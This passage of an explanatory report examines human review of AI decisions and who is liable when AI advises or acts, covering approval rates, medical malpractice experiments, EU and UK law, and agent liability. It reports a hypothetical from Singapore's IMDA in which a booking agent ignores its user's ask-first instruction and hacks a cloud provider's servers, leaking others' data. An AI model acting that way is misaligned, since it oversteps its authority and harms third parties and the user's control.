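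A 97% approval rate could mean that users aren't looking or that the agent rarely proposes anything bad. If 3 of 100 commands are dangerous and the user refuses exactly those, the approval rate is 97%. If 10 are dangerous and the user refuses only 2 of them, plus 1 harmless command, the approval rate is still 97%, but 8 dangerous commands have run.

To tell these users apart, a company has to know which proposals were bad. It can plant some bad proposals itself, just as airports insert images of weapons into luggage X-rays. It can also track how many approved actions users later reverse, or check whether people refuse risky commands more often than routine ones. The time people spend on each request helps at the extremes, since nobody can read a long command in half a second.

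In a study Anthropic paid for, 1,053 professional testers worked on a coding project and at some point saw a clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary one. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making that automated check the default. The results may understate how careful real users are, because the testers had less to lose than people working on their own code. This difference is less likely to explain the decline over a session, since the testers' own code wasn't at stake at the beginning either. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

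Part of the problem is what agents show users. Claude Code's users refuse only 3% of individual requests but 39% of the plans it presents, perhaps because plans are in plain language and so are easier to judge. Most approval requests in commercial agents show one line of raw code, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the request didn't explain what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run any code the script contains.

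### Where to spend twenty minutes

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget and asks how best to spend it. The number of errors that get through is:

actions × error rate × share of errors the reviewer misses

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day and 5% of them are wrong, which makes 10 errors. These numbers and the ones that follow are invented. The reviewer has 20 minutes. If they spend 6 seconds on every action and miss 80% of the errors, 200 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 8 errors get through. Alternatively, they could spend a minute on each of the 20 riskiest actions and miss only 20% of the errors there, but they would miss every error in the other 180. Which is better depends on how many of the errors are among those 20:

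| Errors among the 20 riskiest actions | Errors that get through: all 200 reviewed briefly | Errors that get through: 20 reviewed carefully |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 (no better than chance) | 8 | 0.2 + 9 = 9.2 |
| 2.5 of 10, on average | 8 | 0.5 + 7.5 = 8 |
| 6 of 10 | 8 | 1.2 + 4 = 5.2 |

Careful review lets fewer errors through than brief review only if the ranking puts more than a quarter of all errors in the top tenth. But errors also differ in cost. If an error costs $1,000 among the 20 riskiest actions and $10 elsewhere, brief review lets through $872 of harm a day and careful review $290, even in the first row, where the ranking is useless for finding errors. It is usually easier to tell that an action would be expensive to get wrong than that it is wrong. A large payment to a new recipient is worth a minute of someone's time even if the agent is nearly always right about payments.

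The main danger is a harmful action that looks harmless, because nobody reviews it. A reviewer can reserve a few minutes to check a random sample of the other 180 actions and see whether the ranking is missing anything.

Swedish doctors tested a more cautious version of this approach in the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the AI group, software scored mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram. The AI approach reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

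*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* reports that sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The rate of cancers found between screenings was 12% lower with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. The software both sorted the mammograms and helped radiologists detect cancers, so the trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the sorting. At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, whereas the reviewer in the example ignores 180 actions.

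### What counts as review in law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. A company can try to avoid the restriction by having a person make the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice decided a case in December 2023 in which a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a score and that the bank had made the decision.

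The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's decision counted, the applicant would struggle to find out how the score worked, because the bank didn't know and SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain. The ruling, like the American test of control in fact, is based on who determines the outcome in practice rather than who formally decides.

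To show that its staff make the decisions themselves, a lender would need records of how often they depart from the score, and why. Close agreement with the score doesn't prove inattention, any more than a 97% approval rate does. But the ruling seems to depend on how much weight the score carries, so Article 22 might still apply to the score if staff checked it carefully but nearly always agreed with it.

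Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision came from profiling. The Act doesn't define meaningful involvement, though ministers can make regulations about it. A regulator could reasonably ask what the reviewer saw, how long they spent, whether they had the power to change the result and how often they used it, and Cigna's 1.2-second reviews would be hard to defend under this test.

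The Act also allows more automated decisions than before, as long as people can contest them and have a person intervene. Review on request focuses on cases where someone thinks there is a mistake, but it misses people who don't realize they could complain.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Deployers have a separate duty to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, two people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

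These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as credit and employment, as Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

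A developer could try to satisfy Article 14 with a stop button, a manual and a warning about automation bias. But flawed advice lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan even after 20 hours of training, so a warning is weak evidence that oversight will work. Regulators could instead ask for test results showing how many planted errors typical overseers catch at their normal pace. The test should include the end of a long session, because people like Anthropic's testers might catch one error in six at the start and only one in 20 after 50 requests.

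## Who is liable when a person followed the AI's advice

If a doctor follows bad advice from software and a patient is harmed, the patient will usually sue the doctor, who made the decision, owed the patient a duty of care and has insurance. Holding the developer liable is harder. American courts have mostly hesitated to apply product liability to health care software, apparently because they see it as a tool that makes recommendations while a physician decides. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, which covers the UK and Ireland, describes a similar reluctance to hold developers liable. Having a doctor review the software's advice therefore affects who pays for errors, even if the review doesn't catch any.

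Many doctors expect to be liable if they follow an AI's advice and it causes harm. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents thought the radiologist would bear legal responsibility if an AI system caused harm, while 41% favored sharing it with the manufacturer. One participant interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* expected psychiatrists to remain at fault because "the doctor is still supposed to be overseeing it". Investment advisers face a similar risk, since following an AI blindly can breach their duty of care.

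### When following the advice is negligent

To win a malpractice case in the United States, a patient generally has to show that the doctor's care fell below the standard of care and that this caused an injury. The standard is roughly what a competent doctor in the same specialty would do with the resources available. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, worked out what this means for a doctor who receives advice from AI. Their article uses the example of a patient with ovarian cancer, for whom the standard treatment is a particular dose of the drug bevacizumab every three weeks. The AI can recommend that dose or another one, its advice can be right or wrong for this patient, and the doctor can follow or reject it:

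| The AI's advice | Was it right? | What the doctor did | Result for the patient | Is the doctor probably liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Yes | Followed it | Good | No |
| Standard dose | Yes | Rejected it | Injury | **Yes** |
| Standard dose | No | Followed it | Injury | No |
| Standard dose | No | Rejected it | Good | No |
| Nonstandard dose | Yes | Followed it | Good | No |
| Nonstandard dose | Yes | Rejected it | Injury | No |
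| Nonstandard dose | No | Followed it | Injury | **Yes** |
| Nonstandard dose | No | Rejected it | Good | No |

In half the cases, there is no injury and so no claim. In the two cases where the doctor is probably liable, the doctor gave a nonstandard dose that injured the patient. Whether the AI recommended that dose makes no difference. A doctor who gives the standard dose is protected even if the AI correctly advised against it.

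The law thus encourages doctors to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, as MedTech Dive noted. Suppose an AI recommends a nonstandard dose for 100 patients. The standard dose would injure 20 of them and the AI's dose would injure 10 (these numbers are invented). A doctor who follows the AI prevents 10 injuries but may be liable for the 10 that still happen, while a doctor who ignores it is probably liable for none of the 20.

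Real cases are more complicated than the grid. There may be no single standard treatment, and it is often hard to prove that a different dose would have worked. Courts also generally protect doctors who follow the practice of a respectable minority of their profession.

Two of the answers in the grid could change as AI becomes more common. If enough competent doctors start following nonstandard advice from AI, doing so may meet the standard of care, and a doctor who injures a patient that way would have a defense. Rejecting good nonstandard advice could also become negligent, but probably more slowly, because the respectable minority rule protects doctors who keep to older methods. FDA clearance and professional guidelines could speed up both changes. Even so, Gerke told Medical Economics in October 2025 that doctors were still safest using AI to confirm their own judgment.

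In 2019, the legal scholars Michael Froomkin and Ian Kerr and the computer scientist Joelle Pineau warned that if the law changes and rejecting AI advice becomes legally dangerous, doctors may defer to the AI so often that they lose the skills they would need to notice when it gets worse.

### What mock jurors think

Courts have decided too few cases about medical AI to show whether the grid is right, so researchers have put hypothetical cases to members of the public. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, turned the ovarian cancer example into an experiment. They recruited a representative sample of American adults in March 2020, excluded about a third of them, mostly for failing comprehension checks, and analyzed the remaining 1,356 responses.

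Each participant read one of four versions of the story. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or a nonstandard 4,500 mg, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient always came to harm. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. Higher scores mean less risk of liability:

| Dose the doctor gave | The AI had recommended it | The AI had recommended the other dose |
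|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Nonstandard | 5.09 | 3.87 |

If participants had followed the grid, only the dose would have mattered. Giving the standard dose helped the doctor by 0.68 points. But giving the dose the AI recommended, whether or not it was the standard one, helped by 1.22 points, nearly twice as much.

Hindsight may partly explain this result. The patient was always harmed, so any doctor who rejected the AI's advice had rejected advice that turned out to be right. Participants also heard no expert witnesses, and most real malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how jurors might lean than of how many doctors would lose malpractice cases.

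In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults and found the same pattern, but weaker. The AI's support raised a doctor's rating by 0.42 points, and choosing the standard dose raised it by 0.29. The researchers also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. These physicians gave a doctor who followed the AI about 6 points out of 7, whether the dose was standard or not. They gave 5.8 to a doctor who rejected nonstandard advice and 5.3 to one who rejected standard advice. The physicians seemed to give the AI more weight than the American laypeople did, although doctors might be expected to defend medical custom. They all worked at one of four university hospitals, so they may not be typical of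 the experts German courts use.

A doctor who rejects an unusual dose can at least point to the standard one, but a radiologist who overlooks something on a scan has no such fallback. The mistake looks worse if an AI system spotted the problem. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 members of the public considered two lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist had missed a chest abnormality in a patient who later died. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned the AI's error rates.

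In every version of the brain bleed case, the radiologist missed the bleed. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI. The share was half when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

When the AI had also missed the bleed, the share of participants siding with the patient fell from half to a third if they learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suspects that people assume AI gets everything right unless told otherwise. Error rates also matter when a radiologist dismisses a warning. If only one in ten of a system's warnings turns out to be a real bleed, a radiologist who dismisses one is usually right, but a jury that doesn't know this may treat the dismissal as reckless.

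The same group then tested whether the radiologist's routine affects blame. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Of the 142 told that the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 (75%) decided that the radiologist had failed in their duty to the patient. Of the 140 told that the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the result, 74 (53%) decided the same. The 53% is close to the 56% who blamed the radiologist in the earlier study when there was no AI, though the participants were different.

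A first reading without AI is therefore useful legal protection, but it takes time and may not be the most accurate method. In the trial of an AI "teammate" with 70 clinicians, those who saw the AI's opinion first did slightly better than those who gave their own opinion first.

### The pressure to defer

These results give doctors a reason to agree with the AI whether or not they believe it. Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." A radiologist who thinks a warning is false can order another test to be safe, which causes the patient worry and discomfort at everyone's expense. A British family doctor who responded to the survey in *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine* feared that patients would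 sue doctors "for not doing a million tests that ChatGPT suggested". Some hospitals also store the AI's findings permanently with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*, so a patient's lawyer may easily find a warning that the doctor dismissed.

But the experiments measure blame after an injury, and doctors can also avoid lawsuits by avoiding injuries. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor who is confident the AI's advice will harm the patient should reject it, even if juries tend to favor doctors who follow AI. The pressure to defer is probably strongest when the doctor is unsure. An independent opinion could be most useful in those same cases, but a doctor who has learned to defer to the AI no longer provides one.

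### When warning the doctor is enough

Manufacturers normally have to warn people about the dangers of their products. For prescription drugs and many medical devices, most American states apply the learned intermediary rule, which lets a manufacturer meet this duty by adequately warning the doctor instead of the patient. The reasoning is that the doctor knows the patient's history, can weigh the risk against the alternatives and can explain it in terms the patient understands.

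Suppose a developer trains a dosing model mostly on data from white patients and tells oncologists that it may be unreliable for other groups. An oncologist uses it for a Black patient anyway and doesn't check the dose. If a court applied the rule to this software, the developer would have a good defense to a failure-to-warn claim, and the patient would have a stronger claim against the oncologist. If the developer had said nothing, the patient could blame the developer for the missing warning. The rule covers only warnings, so in either case the patient could still argue that the model's design was defective, if the court treated the software as a product.

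Some of the information in such a warning, such as how well an algorithm works for different groups of patients, is also what the FDA wants developers to disclose so that clinicians can independently review the advice. The same document could therefore help keep software from being regulated as a device and shift liability to the doctor who received it. That is fair if the doctor can use the information, but a page of validation statistics may help the developer's legal defense more than it helps the patient.

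The rule weakens when no doctor makes a decision. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, a manufacturer can warn health care providers instead of patients if the providers are in a position to reduce the risk. If the manufacturer knows, or has reason to know, that they won't be, it has to warn the patient. The Ninth Circuit had already reached a similar result in *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a case about a polio vaccine. Mass clinics gave the vaccine to everyone who came, without a doctor weighing each person's risk, so the manufacturer had to make sure that warnings reached the people taking it.

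In the later phases of Utah's pilot, Doctronic's software resembles those clinics. A physician's name is on each prescription, but the physician sees the case only after the pharmacy has received the prescription, if at all. Warning that physician about a weakness in the software wouldn't protect the patient who is about to take the drug. A doctor who has ten seconds to approve each recommendation is a harder case, because the doctor does make a decision, but a patient could argue that nobody can reduce a risk in ten seconds.

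### The reviewer as a shield

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

*Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) explains how contracts and product liability law can produce this result. A developer's manual requires the user to supervise the system, and the developer's warranty and liability terms refer to the manual. When the system fails and the user doesn't correct it in time, the developer argues that the user's failure caused the harm. But the user agreed to supervise the system without knowing how it works or tends to fail.

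Tschider's main example is Tesla, whose manual tells drivers using its driver assistance features to stay alert and in control at all times. Justine Hsu sued after her Tesla swerved into a curb and the airbag broke her jaw. She lost in 2023, and later that year Tesla won another case, over a crash that killed a driver. But in August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility for a fatal crash and the driver the rest.

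In medicine, a doctor's liability may shield the AI's developer, but an injured patient can still collect from the doctor's insurer. A Tesla driver who is both the supervisor and the injured person gets nothing after losing in court. The main harm in medicine is that a developer that rarely pays for its errors has less reason to fix them. Shefali Patil, a management professor, complained in Medical Economics that doctors now have to "flawlessly interpret technology even its creators can't fully explain".

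Price and Cohen (2023) add in *Locating Liability for Medical AI* that the same system can perform very differently from one place to another. If a sepsis alarm works well at the hospital that helped develop it but badly at another, a doctor at the second hospital would struggle to discover this from individual patients. The hospital or the developer could find the problem by comparing the alarm's results across hundreds of patients, so holding only the doctor liable makes the person least able to detect the problem pay the damages.

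Tschider wants to shift liability toward the people "outside the loop" who design, train and test the system. Tschider suggests, for example, that courts require companies with more control over the AI to hand over more evidence in a lawsuit. Tschider considers giving reviewers more information in advance less promising, because even a system's designers may be unable to explain a particular output.

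### What a professional can catch

The best reason to keep reviewers liable is that they have information the system lacks. A patient may mention an allergy that never reached the medical record, or look much sicker than the blood results suggest. A better model wouldn't help if it never received that information. A professional can also recognize an absurd recommendation, such as a high dose of thalidomide for a pregnant woman with mild nausea, since the drug causes severe birth defects. Even Tschider accepts that surgeons and pilots are better placed than ordinary users to challenge an AI, because their expertise doesn't come from it.

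An economic argument supports the same conclusion. Liability prevents the most harm at the least cost when it falls on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. Suppose one in 10,000 of an AI's recommendations would cause $500,000 of harm, an average of $50 per recommendation. A doctor can check each one in a minute, which costs $4. If the check catches half of the harmful errors, it prevents an average of $25 of harm, so a doctor who skips it is careless. If the doctor is so rushed that the check catches only one error in 20, it prevents $2.50 of harm and costs more than it saves. Holding the doctor liable would then compensate the patient without making anyone much safer.

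The developer may have a cheaper solution for errors that come from the model itself. Over 100,000 recommendations, the errors in this example would cause about $5 million of harm. Careful checks by doctors would cost $400,000 and still leave $2.5 million of harm. If the developer could remove the errors for $1 million, that would be the better investment, but a rule that made only doctors liable would give it little reason to spend the money. But the doctor may be the only person who can catch errors that depend on what the patient said in the room.

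Freeing reviewers from all liability would also be a mistake, because it would remove one of their reasons to read what they sign. Cigna's doctors already seem to have read very little before denying claims in batches.

Both the critics of the liability shield and its defenders have reason to accept that a reviewer should be liable for an error when they had the time, information and power to refuse the AI's advice. A court can fairly ask a radiologist why they dismissed a correct warning if they knew the system's error rates, had time to read the scan twice and could order another test. When one of these conditions is missing, someone else is usually responsible. If a hospital allows its radiologists 20 seconds per scan, it should share the liability for what they miss at that speed, whether or not it employs them. If a developer knew that its system often missed small bleeds and didn't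 tell the hospital, it should share the liability when a radiologist trusts a false all-clear. If a doctor needs a manager's permission to override the software, the organization that made that rule should be liable for the advice the doctor couldn't refuse.

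## Who is liable when the AI acted

A patient harmed because a doctor followed an AI's advice can usually sue the doctor. When an AI agent acts under standing instructions, nobody has approved the harmful step, so the injured person has to seek compensation from the user who instructed the agent, the deployer that offered it or the developer that built the model. The user can argue that they never asked for the harmful step, the deployer can argue that it didn't train the model, and the developer can argue that it didn't know how anyone would use it.

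### The agent that broke into a server

*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), applies two liability rules to one hypothetical case. IMDA convened a working group of more than 20 people from government, universities, law firms and industry. Some members work for OpenAI, Google and Meta, though the paper doesn't represent their employers' positions.

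In the case, Alice uses a personal assistant from Company Y that can operate a web browser. Y's terms state that the agent may sometimes take unexpected actions and that users remain responsible for them. Alice keeps her phone number and card details in a document stored with a cloud provider, Z. With each new task, she tells the agent to check with her before it buys anything or opens sensitive data that she hasn't already authorized.

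Alice asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance then, so the agent can't open the document, and it hacks into Z's servers to get the data. The break-in prolongs the outage, which costs Z money. It also exposes other customers' documents, and some of those people later lose money to identity theft. The agent's written reasoning shows that it would normally have consulted Alice first, but it concluded that she was asleep and the class might fill up.

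Z and the identity theft victims want compensation. If they sue for negligence, they must first show that someone owed them a duty of care. Harm to somebody was foreseeable, but Singapore law also requires a close enough relationship between the two sides. Y had no direct relationship with the victims, and a duty to everyone whose systems its agent might reach could extend to anyone in the world. One argument for still recognizing a duty is that companies like Y intend people to use their agents at scale, and customers already expect them to fix security flaws.

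If there was a duty, the court has to decide who was careless. The working group started from what each party controlled:

| Party | What it controlled | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training and built-in safeguards | Train the model to follow instructions and avoid illegal acts, and disclose known weaknesses |
| Maker of the browser tool | How the agent clicks and types | Perhaps block websites known to be harmful, though the tool itself worked correctly |
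| Company Y | The agent's design, tools and approval features | Test whether the agent obeys instructions and stays within the law, and add safeguards if it doesn't |
| Alice | Her instructions and the access she gave | Give clear limits and watch the agent work |

Alice has a good defense. She gave clear instructions, and the group suggested judging her as a "reasonable non-technical user". Expecting her to stay up and watch the agent would defeat the purpose of having one. The case against Y is stronger, because an instruction to ask first works only as long as the model follows it, and Y could have tested whether it did. But if Y tested the agent thoroughly and it always asked, Y may have been careful enough too.

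The victims also have to prove that the carelessness caused their loss. The agent's reasoning helps Alice because it suggests that better instructions would have made no difference. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its behavior. The victims would also struggle to separate the effects of the model's training, Y's design and Alice's prompt. Some members of the group thought a claimant could find it nearly impossible to pinpoint what went wrong.

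Finally, the type of loss must be foreseeable, but the way it happened need not be. A company that deploys a trading agent can foresee financial loss, so it may be liable even if the agent causes that loss by stealing from other people's accounts. It is harder to say whether a break-in by a booking assistant is a new type of harm or only an unexpected way of causing financial loss. Some members argued that everyone now knows agents behave unpredictably, so anyone who builds or uses one has foreseen the risk. But that argument would make every loss foreseeable, so the requirement would no longer limit liability.

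The agent may therefore have broken in even though everyone took reasonable care. In that case, negligence law leaves the loss with Z and the identity theft victims, who had no part in deciding to use an agent.

Under strict liability, the victims would probably win the same case, because they wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless. In the version the group discussed, the law would name several parties, such as the model developer, the system provider and the deployer, and a victim could claim from any of them. Those parties would divide the bill according to their responsibility. Because they could spend a long time disputing their shares, the law could also name one company to pay first and recover the money from the others later.

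Alice's liability would then depend on whether she counted as a deployer or a user. The group briefly considered calling her a deployer, because she set the agent's goals and limits, but decided to treat her as a user. As a deployer, she could owe Z money for a break-in that she had tried to prevent.

The group disagreed about whether strict liability suits AI agents. Harm from an agent can spread widely, so companies might stay out of a market where they couldn't estimate their losses. Users might also be less careful if someone else always paid. Companies that invested in safety would be liable on the same terms as those that didn't, though their agents should cause fewer accidents and so cost them less in damages. Others replied that even a careful company chose to release an agent it knew to be unpredictable.

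Possible compromises include a cap on damages, a rule limited to high-risk uses or consumer products, and a limit on how far the harm can be from the agent's action. If companies had to compensate only victims one step away, Z could presumably recover its losses, but the people whose data leaked from Z's servers could not, though they had even less chance than Z to protect themselves.

### What a principal answers for

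Agency law governs people who act for others, and its rules might also apply to software that people call an agent. An agent's contract generally binds the principal, the person or company the agent acts for, if the principal authorized the contract or led the other side to believe so. Kolt (2026) explains in *Governing AI Agents* that a principal is also liable for an agent's wrongful conduct if it was within the agent's actual authority or the principal later approved it. A principal who was careless in choosing, training or supervising an agent is liable for the resulting harm. Employers have broader liability, which covers wrongs that employees commit in the course of their jobs.

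The Restatement (Third) of Agency says that "at present" computer programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", not agents. Some scholars think this is already out of date. But an agency relationship requires both sides to consent, and the agent owes duties that a court can enforce. Software can't consent in the legal sense, and it has no money to pay damages.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, also argues that current law treats AI agents as tools. Some scholars would make the software a legal person and hold it liable directly. Lawmakers would then have to decide which legal acts it can perform, give it assets and appoint a human to represent it. Herbosch thinks this proposal and vicarious liability are both misplaced, because they assume that software could commit a wrong of its own.

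Applying agency law anyway would discourage companies from overseeing their AI. A principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control the principal has. A shop that hires an independent courier firm usually isn't liable for the courier's driving, because it doesn't control how the courier drives. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Matthew Oliver's warning that, by the same reasoning, companies could avoid liability by failing to control their software. A deployer could then reduce its liability by removing the step where a person approves the AI's actions.

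The limits of an agent's authority cause another problem. Alice's agent disobeyed her, so under ordinary agency principles she could argue that the break-in was outside its authority. If a human assistant had broken in, Z could at least sue the assistant.

The tool approach avoids both problems but doesn't settle whom the victims can sue. Unless a stricter rule applies, the owner of a tool is liable only for using it carelessly, so the victims still have to prove negligence or a defect.

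Kolt still finds parts of agency law useful as a model. The rule on careless selection and supervision could apply to companies that design, deploy or supervise AI agents. A human agent also has to interpret instructions reasonably. If a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website, the user hasn't said which products the agent may sell or how it may market them, but a reasonable agent would know not to commit fraud.

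Lawmakers might also do harm if they copied the rule that human agents with special skills must meet a higher standard. An AI agent built for medicine or tax might then have to meet a higher standard than a general one doing the same work. According to Kolt, large developers might respond by avoiding specialized agents and leaving them to companies with less money and weaker safety work. Kolt prefers to divide liability by considering who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right.

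### An airline's chatbot and an exchange's glitch

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a rare decision about whether a company can disclaim responsibility for its AI. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's actual policy didn't allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

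Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so it was liable for negligent misrepresentation and had to pay about C$650 in damages. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason for a customer to check one part of the website against another.

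This was a small claim, and the decision doesn't bind other courts. It was also about advice, because Moffatt decided to buy the ticket himself. The airline's argument would be no stronger if the chatbot had booked the ticket, because the software would still belong to the airline and the customer would have made no decision between the software's action and the loss.

A different question is whether the owner of software that makes a deal by itself can get out of the deal. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), which IMDA discusses, a glitch at a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange led a trading firm's algorithm to sell Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange wanted to cancel the trades as an obvious mistake, but the court upheld them because the trading firm's programmer hadn't known about the mistake when he wrote the program. A dissenting judge would have asked whether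 any reasonable trader who knew what was happening would have recognized an error.

The programmer's knowledge is a sensible guide when a program follows fixed rules, as this one did. It is much less useful for an AI agent, which may make choices that no programmer considered. The dissenting judge's approach would be easier to apply to agents but would leave businesses less certain that their deals would stand.

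In the United States, most states have adopted a uniform law under which software can form a contract even if nobody reviewed the terms. Heyneman, whose agent agreed to the sponsorship in Davos while he slept, therefore could not get out of the deal just because he was asleep. He could argue that he never authorized a commitment of that size and that the businessman had no good reason to think he had. Contract law offers an answer when an agent makes an unwanted deal, but not in Alice's case, because she had no contract with the people whose data leaked.

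### Europe's new rules on defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, including software that customers use only through the cloud. An agent launched earlier can still come under the directive if an update or its own continued learning changes it substantially.

Under the 1985 directive, a maker could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it first sold the product. Makers can often alter an AI agent after the sale, unlike a kettle, so the new directive removes this defense for defects caused by software or updates within the maker's control, or by the lack of an update needed for safety. If Y's agent began ignoring instructions after an update in March, Y couldn't defend itself by proving that the original version obeyed them.

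The victim must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. The directive makes this easier to prove in several ways:

- Once the victim has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If it doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective.
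- The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent that kind of harm.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect to anyone, though member states may restrict this defense. But it can't use its terms of service to exclude liability under the directive, so Y's disclaimer would not help.

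These rules deal with much of the difficulty of proof that worried IMDA's working group. The larger gap is in the losses they cover. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't exclusively for professional use, or the loss of data that they don't use professionally. Financial loss alone isn't enough, and neither is a violation of privacy. If the agents in this report's examples were in Europe, the results would be roughly these:

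| What the agent does | Could the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Renews a prescription that injures the patient | Yes, if the software was defective |
| Deletes a family's only copy of its photos | Yes, if the software was defective |
| Pays a fraudulent $900 invoice | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Breaks into Z's servers and prolongs the outage | No, because Z is a company |
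| Exposes documents, which leads to identity theft | Probably not, because the loss is financial and the leak a violation of privacy |

The directive would therefore do little or nothing for the victims in IMDA's case.

The directive also treats information differently from software. Under its preamble, information is not a product, so the maker of a chatbot could argue that bad advice is only bad information. That argument would be hard to make about software that changed an insulin dose itself.

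American product liability law is less favorable to victims. Some courts may still regard software as a service rather than a product. Makers are strictly liable for manufacturing defects, such as a cracked part in one car, but for a design defect, the victim generally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. According to Herbosch, the law usually treats an AI's mistakes as design defects, so the victim again has to argue about what was reasonable. Herbosch suggests treating poor training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make the developer strictly liable in many more cases. American product liability law also generally excludes purely financial losses.

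### What California changed

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants from arguing that they aren't liable because an AI system acted autonomously. A company in Air Canada's position could not argue in a California court that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

AB 316 removes one defense but doesn't make anyone automatically liable. The claimant still has to establish a legal basis for the claim, such as negligence or a defective product, and prove that the defendant's conduct or product caused the harm. The law also expressly allows defendants to raise other defenses and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

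If Alice's case came up in California, AB 316 would bar Y from arguing that it was blameless because the agent decided to hack Z by itself. Y could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the hacking, or that the fault lay in the model it had licensed. Defendants who say "the AI acted autonomously" often mean that they didn't expect its behavior, so AB 316 will matter most where a defendant has no other defense.

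### Who should answer for the agent

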